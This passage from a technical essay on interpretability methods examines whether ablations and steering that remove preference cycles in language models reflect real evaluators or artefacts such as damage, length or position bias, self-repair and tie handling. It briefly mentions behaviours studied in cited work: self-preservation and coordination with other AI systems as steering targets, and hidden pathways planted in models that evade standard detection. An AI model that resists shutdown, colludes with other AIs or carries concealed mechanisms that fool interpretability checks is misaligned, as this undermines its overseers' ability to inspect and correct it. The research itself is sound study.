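An ablation could easily remove such an ability by accident, because the larger parts of a language model serve many purposes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they identified the most important attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. They then ablated these components and measured the loss of accuracy.

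For components larger than individual neurons, ablating a task's own components hurt that task barely more than ablating another task's components did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of identifying components and 5.4 with another. With individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Addition was an exception among the larger components, since ablating those that only addition relied on removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Ablating a whole MLP block because it seems to carry a preference is likely to remove other things too.

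### What ablation puts in place of the missing part

An ablation has to replace the value it removes with another. Suppose a component outputs 8 when the first product in the prompt is cheap and 12 when it is expensive.

| Method | Replacement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | 0, which never occurs normally |
| Mean ablation | the component's average output over many prompts | 10, which never occurs normally |
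| Resampling ablation | the component's output on another prompt, picked at random | 8 or 12, often the wrong one |

Projection ablation removes a direction instead of a component. If h is the list of activations and u is a vector of length 1 along the direction, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

This sets the activations' component along u to zero and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. It is zero ablation along a single direction, and it has the same weakness if the normal values along that direction are far from zero.

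During training, the network's later layers learned to handle 8 and 12. They never received 0 or 10, so training did not determine how they would respond to either value. Resampling uses only values that occur, but it can combine a signal for "cheap" with other activations that indicate an expensive product, and the network may never have processed that combination either.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical version of this argument. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. An experimenter combines the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, r). Both states are normal, but the combination (r, r) is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper proves that the same thing can happen with almost any shape,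 and it reports such departures with three common types of intervention. A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it.

An ablation can do damage by removing information or by inserting a harmful replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these deletion and spoofing. To separate them, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. Like the other replacements, this constant contains no information about the prompt, so any extra harm from another method must come from spoofing.

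One test gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, sentences in which it had to work out which of two named people receives something. For the median component, replacing its output with the least harmful constant did only 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average, and 17.7% as much as replacing it with its output on another input. Most of the harm from these three standard methods therefore came from the values they inserted.

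Researchers disagree about which standard ablation method is safest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean ablation and resampling because they keep a model closer to its usual activations, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice. But in the image-recognition networks studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that affect results but that researchers often leave unstated.

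Ablations are therefore worth repeating with several replacement values. If the restored ranking changes with the replacement, as it does in the circular comparator, the replacement probably created that ranking.

An unfamiliar state can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways did nothing on any ordinary test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the activations outside their normal range. Many interventions then produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. Two standard measures of how far the activations had moved from normal could not identify these cases, and on one task they did worse than guessing.

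This may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual neurons. The share was about 30% in one setting with unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, which was designed to keep the intervention away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

### How much damage steering does

Steering adds to the activations instead of removing something from them, but it can also damage the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how much damage remains when the experimenter tries to limit it.

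The experiment tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. For each behaviour, Raj took pairs of opposite answers to the same questions and averaged the difference between their activations. Adding the resulting vector should push a model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it should push the model away.

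Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. A steering strength was acceptable only if it kept the loss of accuracy within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, which test academic knowledge, science and common sense. The 95% confidence interval had to be within the budget, except at its upper end. Raj took the acceptable strength with the largest effect on behaviour and tested it unchanged on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each budget.

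| Budget | Cases with an acceptable strength above zero | Passed on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

To pass, a case had to keep both its effect on behaviour and its capability. The effects on behaviour were stable, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Under the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 cases kept their effect, but only 9 kept their capability within 1 point. Raj acknowledges that some of the capability failures may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than a real loss.

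Raj also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed behaviour as much. The 109 distinct combinations of vector, layer and strength each faced 20 directions from each of three families:

- random directions of the same length
- directions computed from the same pairs of answers, but with the labels of each pair swapped at random
- random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real vector did

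The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while no family of controls averaged more than 1.4 points in any model. The third family is the most relevant to damage because it matches the amount of disruption, although Raj used it to study shifts in behaviour, not transitivity.

These controls show that the vectors had specific effects, but they don't rule out damage. Raj tested the vectors chosen under the 3-point budget on two measures that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%, and stronger interventions generally raised it more.

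The GSM8K loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases when each was tested separately. This doesn't rule out losses in the other 42, because Raj used only 64 questions per case. Each question is worth 1.6 points, so a case could lose several points without the loss being distinguishable from chance.

Steering also caused missing answers. Raj had the models write freely, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Even with that limit, Llama 3.1 failed to finish its answer to 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and to 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts from the comparison. If a pairwise experiment lost 7 answers in 24, only 36% of its triads would be complete.

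Removing a part of the model can change even more choices. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Skipping a single attention or MLP sub-block changed the model's next move in up to 29.2% of cases. They interpret this as disruption, since skipping a sub-block was not meant to produce any particular move. When they steered the model towards a particular move, it made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size.

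A large effect on choices is therefore not evidence that a component contains an evaluator. But disruption of this size would not normally remove cycles. If it reversed 29.2% of pairwise choices at random, a 5% rate of cyclic triads would rise to about 22%. The reversals would have to follow a pattern to remove cycles, as they do when a single attribute is lost.

### Checks for damage

Researchers can detect missing answers by reporting the share of usable answers and the number of cycles per complete triad. They can check whether the model can still read the options by asking it questions about them. Okcu and colleagues wrote 38 questions about their grid, such as whether the agent has the key, whether there is a wall on a given side, and what each move would lead to. For the products, researchers would ask which one costs less and which one is better.

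A model may answer correctly but not use the information when it chooses. In three cases Okcu and colleagues describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said the wall was there. Another check is to give the model pairwise choices with known answers, in the same format as the preference test. Factual questions, such as those about city populations that Chawla and colleagues used, can test whether the model can still handle the format. Pairs that differ in only one attribute can test whether that attribute still affects its choices.

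The results should differ between the explanations. The following table gives an example for a model that originally weighed price against quality, assuming that missing answers occur at random.

| | Missing answers | Price unreadable | Price evaluator silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of usable answers | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cycles per complete triad | unchanged | fall | fall |
| "Which one costs less?" | correct when it answers | guesses | correct |
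| Same quality, very different prices | cheaper one when it answers | guesses | guesses |

Only the direct question about price separates the last two columns, so an experiment that measures choices alone can't tell them apart.

Some preference studies already report other properties alongside transitivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes completeness, which requires the model to state a preference at all, and monotonicity, which requires it to prefer an option that is better in some respect and no worse in any other. Every model scored at least 0.957 out of 1 on transitivity, but two scored almost zero on reflexivity, which tests whether a model treats nearly identical options alike. A high transitivity score can therefore occur alongside serious faults elsewhere.

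The last check is a capability test that was not used to choose the intervention, since Raj's results show how misleading the tests used for tuning can be. It should use prompts similar to those in the preference test. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, steered a small model on prompts in English and four other languages. Steering usually kept its intended effect in the other languages, but 11 of 13 methods reduced the relevance of answers more there than in English.

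The tests also need enough questions. At 90% accuracy, 64 questions give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and 400 questions reduce it to about 3.

### Small average losses

If the altered model lost only a point or two on standard tests, that is reasonable evidence that severe, widespread damage didn't make its cycles disappear, because such damage tends to be obvious. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), for example, steering cut accuracy from 66% to 46% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 87% to 73% in one with 70 billion, and the answers became much less coherent.

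However, a model can lose the ability to read an entire attribute while its average score barely changes. Suppose 2% of the questions in a benchmark require comparing two prices, and the model normally gets 90% of these right. If it can no longer read prices and has to guess between two answers, its accuracy on these questions falls by 40 points and its overall accuracy by 0.8 points. That overall drop is smaller than the strictest of Raj's budgets, but losing the ability to read prices would remove every cycle from the product choices.

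In an average score, gains on some tests can also hide losses on others. Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, but the ranking of the methods depended on which side effect the researchers measured. Weak steering sometimes improved performance on unrelated tests.

A large loss of capability doesn't prove that damage removed the cycles either, because one intervention could both disable an evaluator and harm other abilities. Damage is a more likely explanation if the model lost an ability that its choices depended on. If the model scores 10 points lower in mathematics but still answers every comparison and reads every attribute correctly, the lower score gives little reason to think that damage removed the cycles.

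## Could the altered model be falling back on one simple rule?

An altered model can answer every comparison and read every attribute correctly, yet choose by a rule that has little to do with its original preferences. Suppose a model's choices among three answers form a cycle. Answer A has 120 words, B has 80 and C has 40. After an ablation, the model always picks the longer answer, so it picks A over B, B over C and A over C. Its choices are now transitive, but the content of the answers no longer affects them.

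Any rule that gives each option one fixed number and picks the option with the higher number produces a transitive ranking, because numbers are ordered. The number could be the answer's length, the familiarity of its subject, the fluency of its wording, its place in the alphabet or even how many times it uses the letter e. Cycles can arise only when options tie, because something else then has to decide between them.

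The cyclic sum doesn't reveal such a rule either, since it is zero for any rule that scores options on a fixed scale. So transitivity can't show whether the surviving rule was one of the model's original evaluators. A researcher could learn more by rewriting the answers without changing their content, first so that the longer answers become the shorter ones, and then so that all are the same length.

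| | Original | Lengths reversed | Lengths equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in A, B and C | 120, 80, 40 | 40, 80, 120 | 80, 80, 80 |
| A model that picks the longer answer | A, B, C | C, B, A | none |
| A model that ranks the content A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The two models make identical choices on the original answers, and no number of repetitions would separate them.

### Simple rules that models already follow

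Many language models tend to choose by such features, which makes this explanation more plausible. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from true and false factual statements, leaving some terse and padding others with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. When a terse and a padded answer had equal content, GPT-4o-mini always picked the padded one. Among the fifteen judges they tested, this preference was strong in several cheap models and nearly absent in the most capable ones.

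One weak judge, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, came close to following a single rule, which was to favour less elaborate answers. When the researchers used its verdicts to pick the five best answers out of 30, they found 12% of them, compared with an average of 17% for picking at random.

Other measurements are mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some judges prefer longer answers, Claude slightly prefers shorter ones, and GPT-4o is close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on a standard set of questions. The largest bias was GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.010.

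The results for GPT-4o-mini come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Ordinary answers usually differ in quality, so a judge can consider more than how elaborate they are. In Xu, Zeng and colleagues' pairs, the content was equal and only the elaboration differed. An ablation that removes a model's usual grounds for choosing would put it in a similar position, so a bias that has little effect on the intact model's choices could determine all of the altered model's choices.

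Familiarity can also drive choices. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for the lengths. The models often contradicted their own figures. For the smallest models, a simple regression predicted the choices better than those figures did, using only three cues: which river was more popular, which was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and which came first in the prompt. Larger models followed their own figures more often, especially when the figures were accurate.

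Such rules can still affect a model's answers after the stage of training in which they dominate. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and repeatedly asked them which of two countries was larger. The models first picked the country that had appeared more often in their training text, then picked by position in the prompt, and finally, given enough examples, learned to compare areas. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent country. A model with 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the same order.

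Fluency seems to be a weaker influence. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' preferences correlated with differences in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so fluency accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Most of the judges also favoured English answers over those in other languages, and differences in perplexity did not fully explain this.

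All of these experiments used unablated models. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports that models shift to behaviours such as repeating themselves when they lack the knowledge to continue, and that weaker models shift to the simplest ones. This gives some reason to expect simpler behaviour from a model that has lost information. However, the paper studied free writing, so it does not show that an ablated model would choose by length.

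### How to detect a simple rule

Researchers can try to predict the altered model's choices from surface features. Chan and colleagues did this with a logistic regression on how often each country appeared in the training text, its position in the prompt, and its true area. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the regression's accuracy fell. Running the same analysis before and after an intervention would show whether a feature such as length had gone from hardly mattering to explaining nearly all the choices.

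Checking for a simple rule requires more than three options. Suppose researchers test five unrelated features, each of which can rank the options in either direction, such as longest first or shortest first. With three options, the chance that at least one feature reproduces a random ranking is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. With ten options, the chance is about 1 in 360,000.

More options don't help if the features are correlated. Among countries, for instance, area has a correlation of 0.62 with the number of mentions in training text (both on logarithmic scales). Lehmann and colleagues dealt with this by sorting their pairs by four yes-or-no features, including whether the larger item was also the more popular one, and drawing equal numbers of pairs from all 16 combinations. In such a set, a model that chooses by popularity can't appear to be using its own figures.

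Even a balanced set has a limitation if each option appears in only one version. Suppose the choices among A, B and C fit the scores 3, 2 and 1. These may measure quality, with no effect of length. But 120, 80 and 40 words divided by 40 also give 3, 2 and 1, so the answers may be equally good and the model may give one point for every 40 words. Any mixture of the two fits equally well. In general, if θ is an option's quality, x its length and c the effect of length, the choices depend only on

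θ + cx.

Adding δx to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every choice probability unchanged. Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of answers. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how to divide the scores between quality and elaboration. An analyst can still divide them by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated, but the division then comes from that assumption.

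The remedy is to show the model two versions of the same content. Their quality is the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of presentation. Xu, Zeng and colleagues could measure the size of this effect when they analysed their data this way, and more comparisons made the estimate more certain. Rewriting the three answers at different lengths works for the same reason.

Researchers have to rewrite answers carefully, because a 40-word version of a 120-word answer may leave out something important. The kind of text they add also matters. GPT-4o-mini favoured elaboration but penalised obvious filler, so a researcher who lengthened answers with filler could wrongly conclude that the model had no bias toward longer answers. Researchers can use paraphrases of equal length to test for rules based on wording.

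Researchers can also remove differences in style altogether. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints selected from a shared pool, so no set carried its selector's writing style. Judges often favour their own output, but here that preference disappeared when they didn't know which model had made the selection. The usual preference may therefore be a response to style rather than content.

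Another test is to ask which answer is worse as well as which is better. A model that simply picks the longer answer will pick the same one both times. Chan and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the earliest available version of the 32-billion-parameter model. Frequency was the best predictor of its choices in eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent item was usually wrong. Passing this test doesn't rule out a simple rule, because a model that treats longer answers as better would correctly reverse its choices.

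Researchers can compare the new ranking with one they wrote down before the intervention. If they expected a ranking by honesty and got a ranking by word count, the intervention did not leave the evaluator they had in mind.

### Self-repair after an ablation

If a simple rule does explain the new choices, it may have influenced the model before the intervention, or the intervention may have activated it. An intervention can activate a rule because networks often compensate for an ablation. Later parts change their output and make up some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The choices then come from a reorganised network, and subtracting the ablated part from the original network would not predict them.

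*The Hydra Effect* documented this in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. After the researchers ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost support for the model's preferred word. Some attention layers supported the word more strongly, and some MLP layers that had been suppressing it did so less.

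Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network made up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

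By one estimate, normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. Ablating a head usually shrinks the activations, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. At the last step before the answer, this only changes the strength of the remaining signals, so it can strengthen a weak preference for long answers but can't create one.

If the network repaired itself perfectly, the cycles would return too. A fallback rule requires the network to reorganise in a way that changes its choices. These experiments measured how much of the original behaviour returned, so they make a fallback plausible but don't show a model switching to a new rule.

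Researchers also disagree about whether the compensating parts were inactive beforehand. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small predicts which of two named people receives something. Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing the right name. Ablating all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

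Backups are hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if researchers examine components one at a time. They instead measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the three main heads were removed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the backup heads, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

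Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts don't switch on at all. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then weakened and reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed. Within the normal range of the signal, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

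contribution = own + γλ.

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 normally, 0 when absent and −1 when reversed. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of them. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights because they oppose the signal while it is present and stop when it is gone. A part that switched on only after the signal was lost would produce a flat line followed by a rise.

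This is good evidence for standing connections in that task, which had a one-word answer. The researchers also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small, and the seven that followed the line were all counterweights. Gong and colleagues' figures also don't imply that the backup heads were inactive before the ablation, since they were already contributing 0.57.

### Is the simple rule a second evaluator?

The most serious objection to the fallback explanation is that a length rule is itself an evaluator. It gives every option a value, and if researchers can change it without changing the model's other evaluators, it meets the definition. On this view, the experiment correctly showed that the model had two evaluators, one for content and one for length.

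The conclusion that the model had multiple evaluators would be true if the length rule was active from the start and the cycles came from its conflict with an evaluator of content. That would be a less interesting discovery than two competing values.

However, a rule can influence the original choices without contributing to the cycles. For example, the circular comparator described earlier picks A over B, B over C and C over A without scoring any option. Each of these choices has a log-odds margin of 0.866, or a probability of about 70%. We can then add a weak length rule that contributes 0.1 to the log-odds margin for every extra 40 words.

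| | Comparator and length rule | Length rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 72% | 52% |
| B over C | 72% | 52% |
| C over A | 66% | 45% |
| Order | none | A, B, C |
| Cyclic sum | 2.60 | 0 |

Deleting the comparator leaves only a ranking by length. The length rule was already there, but it contributes nothing to the cyclic sum, and the cycle exists without it. The deleted comparator wasn't an evaluator, and neither was the cyclic part of Huang and colleagues' model.

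If the intervention recruited the rule, the rule can't have caused the original cycles, because it wasn't influencing the choices when they occurred. The defender might answer that the rule was a dormant evaluator. This answer has some merit, because Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, on some other text, the same job as the main heads. Shard theory also allows for drives that are active only in some contexts.

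A dormant rule doesn't explain the cycles, which were the evidence for several evaluators. Evidence for a dormant evaluator would have to come from ordinary prompts on which it is active. Being able to follow a rule can't be enough, because a capable model can rank answers by length, alphabetical order or the number of e's if asked, and by that standard it would have an almost unlimited number of evaluators.

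A counterweight is active in the intact model, but its contribution depends on the signal it opposes. If it produces no ranking of its own once that signal is removed, it was not a separate evaluator.

Researchers can distinguish the main possibilities by experimenting on both the intact and altered models. The table applies if they have found the components that carry the length rule, for example with Gong and colleagues' method, and if any conflict involves only length and one other evaluator.

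| Experiment | Length conflict caused the cycles | Length was active but didn't cause them | The intervention recruited the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model: change lengths, keep content | choices shift | choices shift | no effect |
| Intact model: make all lengths equal | cycles disappear | cycles remain | cycles remain |
| Intact model: ablate the length components | cycles disappear | cycles remain | no effect |
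| Altered model: hold the length components at their original outputs | ranking by length remains | ranking by length remains | ranking by length disappears |

Making the answers equal in length is the easiest of these experiments because it needs no access to the model's internals. If the intact model still produces the same cycles, a conflict over length did not cause them, whatever the altered model does.

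Real results may fall between the columns. The backup heads in GPT-2 small already made about a third of their post-ablation contribution before the ablation. A length rule that behaved like this would have influenced the original choices somewhat and the new ones much more. Researchers would then need to test whether its original influence was large enough to produce the cycles.

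## Could the answers have stopped depending on the options?

A length rule still depends on the options. An altered model might ignore them and still give a usable answer to every question, for example by always picking the first option. Whether such a model looks coherent depends on how the researchers arrange the prompts.

### One empty rule in three designs

Suppose an altered model always picks the first option, and researchers test it on ten options, A to J.

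In the first design, the two options always appear in alphabetical order. A comes first in all nine of its comparisons, B in eight and J in none, so a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfect ranking.

In the second design, the researchers show each pair once, with the two options in random order. That order determines the result, so each option is equally likely to win, and about 30 of the 120 triads are cyclic.

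The third design shows each pair in both orders and averages the results. Each option in a pair wins once, so all 45 pairs tie and no strict cycle is possible.

| Design | Pairs with a winner | Cyclic triads | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | 45 | 0 | perfectly consistent |
| One random order per pair | 45 | about 30 | random |
| Both orders, averaged | 0 | 0 | indifferent |

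If the intact model had 10 cyclic triads, the first design would suggest that the intervention had restored transitivity, and the second that it had made the model's choices less transitive. The third would also show no cycles, but a researcher who reported only the number of cycles would miss that there was no ranking either.

An ablation could cause the first case. This happened when the circular comparator lost a coordinate and a slight preference for the first option decided every comparison.

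Random order is safer, but only if the researchers draw a new order for each repetition. If they draw it once and reuse it, a model that always picks the first option gives identical answers every time. All 30 cycles would then look genuine by Maas and colleagues' test, which checks whether choices stay the same across repetitions.

When the bias is partial, the cyclic sum can reveal it. Suppose the model picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever the options are, and each prompt lists its options alphabetically. It picks A over B, B over C and A over C with the same log-odds margin of 2.2. The majority choices are transitive, but the cyclic sum is 2.2 + 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.2. A single evaluator with the first two margins would have a margin of 4.4 for A over C and pick A 98.8% of the time.

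*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It assumes that every option has a fixed score and that position adds a constant to the log-odds margin. The choice probabilities then determine both the scores and the position effect if the comparisons link all the options and at least one loop of comparisons has a nonzero total. To get the total, one moves around the loop from option to option, adding 1 whenever the option being left came first in the comparison and subtracting 1 whenever it came second. A triad's total is never zero, because three terms that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero.

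This result doesn't make a fixed order safe for studying cycles, because the proof assumes fixed scores, which rule out genuine cycles. Without that assumption, a cyclic sum of 2.2 in alphabetical prompts could come from position or from the options themselves. Showing every pair in both orders would distinguish these two causes.

### Labels, constant outputs and refusals

A model may also favour a label, such as "A" or "Option 1". If the first option always has the label A, a preference for A has the same effect as a preference for the first position, and swapping the options reveals either preference.

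Labels that stay with the options are a worse problem. Suppose the ten options always have the letters A to J and the model picks whichever letter comes earlier in the alphabet. Its choices form a perfect ranking in all three designs, even when researchers show both orders, because each letter moves with its option. To detect this, researchers have to assign the labels at random and independently of position, as Chawla and colleagues did with random letters.

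A constant output can also come from the software that records the answers. If a program takes the first capital A or B in the model's reply, a refusal that begins "As an AI" is recorded as a choice of A. If A labels the first option and every prompt presents its options in the order of one fixed list, a model that refuses every question will appear to have a perfectly transitive ranking.

The same problem arises when researchers read probabilities instead of text. An altered model might put 98% of its probability on words that begin a refusal, 1.2% on "A" and 0.8% on "B". If researchers rescale the probabilities of the two labels to add up to 100%, they will record a 60% preference for A. They should report how much probability the valid answers received before rescaling, which here is only 2%. Excluding refusals is better than scoring them as choices, but it leaves incomplete triads, which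 need the corrections described earlier.

### Position bias in current models

Unaltered models already show position bias, sometimes strongly. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders at temperature zero. The table below counts comparisons in which swapping the summaries changed the verdict. The last column converts the paper's estimate of each model's bias into the chance of picking the second of two equally good summaries, ignoring ties.

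| Judge | First place both times | Second place both times | Other changes | Chance of picking second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 99% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 comparisons, and whichever came first in one. A summary in first place needs an estimated advantage of about 4.7 in log-odds to have an even chance of being chosen over the one in second place. If an intervention even moderately weakened this model's response to content, position could decide most of its choices.

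*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the opposite bias for GPT-4o-mini. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The answer labeled Response A won the majority on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini, which is statistically significant, and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, which is not. Yagubyan interprets the first result as a preference for the first position.

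This evidence is weaker than the counts in *BayesJudge*. GPT-4o-mini had written every Response A, so it may have preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Yagubyan also describes the order as random across the 50 trials. If Response A kept its name when it appeared second, a majority for it would reflect the answer rather than its position. In *BayesJudge*, the judge chose the same position before and after the summaries swapped places, so a preference for one summary can't explain the result.

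Position bias varies a great deal between models. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models on three human preference datasets, presenting every comparison in both orders. The estimated bias differed in size and direction, favouring the first option in some models and the second in others.

Researchers therefore can't use a published figure to correct for position bias. They have to measure the bias in their own prompts, before and after the intervention, because the intervention may change it. This is plausible because researchers have found a positional signal inside a Gemma model.

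### How a constant output can score 100%

A study of human preferences shows that a fixed order can be completely misleading. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" language model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a small network, the evaluator, to read the model's activations on two replies and give a score. A positive score meant that the first reply was better. The right answers came from people who had already chosen between the replies.

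In the first version of the study, from April 2026, one pairwise evaluator reached 100% accuracy by producing a constant output. The accuracy test always put the preferred reply first, so any constant positive score got every pair right. A flip test, which swaps the two replies, exposed the problem because the same score then gets every pair wrong.

The study's main evaluator had a milder form of the same fault. Kirin missed it in the first version and reported 95.2% accuracy, then corrected that figure in a second version. A third version, in November, reported new tests in both orders. The evaluator was right on 94.9% of pairs when the preferred reply came first and on 19.2% when it came second. When Kirin combined the scores from the two orders, the accuracy was 64.7%. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first.

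The first version checked swapped pairs with a correlation, which can't detect a constant added to every score. Suppose the content of a pair adds q to the score and the first position always adds 1.26. The score is then 1.26 + q in one order and 1.26 − q in the other. Across many pairs, one score falls as the other rises, so the correlation is −1, the same as for an unbiased evaluator. A completely constant output is easy to detect because its scores don't vary, but a large constant combined with a little real variation passes the check.

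Kirin also tested the evaluator as it stood after each of its five passes through the training data.

| Training pass | Average constant favouring first place | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.53 | 83.0% | 63.7% |
| 2 | +1.26 | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| 3 | +0.83 | 88.6% | 65.0% |
| 4 | −0.04 | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 63.0% | 65.3% |

The evaluator's ability to judge the replies hardly changed. Most of the movement came from the constant, which makes the evaluator seem to become excellent and then very poor when we look at only a single order. An intervention on a language model could shift a similar constant and change the model's choices just as much, even removing its cycles, without changing how it values any option.

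### What to do with ties

The third design leaves 45 ties, and the result then depends on what the researchers do with them.

| Treatment of the 45 ties | Result |
|---|---|
| Give the win to the option higher on the list | perfect ranking, no cycles |
| Pick a winner at random | about 30 cyclic triads |
| Give each option half a win | 4.5 wins each, and no ranking |
| Leave them out | no triad left to test |

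The first treatment may happen by accident, for example when a sorting program leaves options with equal scores in their original order. The third violates the assumption in Kendall and Babington Smith's formula that every comparison has a winner. When each option has 4.5 wins, the formula gives 41.25 cyclic triads, although ten options can't have more than 40.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that when a judge has to choose one option, its choices can't reveal how often it is indifferent. A model that picks A 60% of the time may have a weak preference in every trial, or it may be indifferent in half the trials and pick A 60% of the time in both halves.

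Letting the model declare a tie helps less than one might expect. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models to judge only how well replies followed formatting instructions. Each pair contained a reply and a restyled version, such as a more assertive one, that followed the instructions equally well. The models could declare a tie, and the researchers combined the results from showing each pair in both orders.

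| Judge | Ties when compared | Identical scores when rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

These models are now old, but the result shows that a low tie rate is poor evidence that a model detects a relevant difference between the options. The models often picked an option based on style when they should have declared a tie, and an altered model that can't tell the options apart may similarly pick one based on position.

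A study of cycles should report the tie rate before and after the intervention, because a rise from 5% to 60% could remove most of the cycles by itself. Cai and colleagues excluded one of their 22 models because it declared ties in more than half of its comparisons on every dataset. Among the other 21, the tie rate ranged from 0.2% to 24.7%, depending on the model and the dataset. They left out the remaining ties, but counting them as half-wins led to the same qualitative conclusions.

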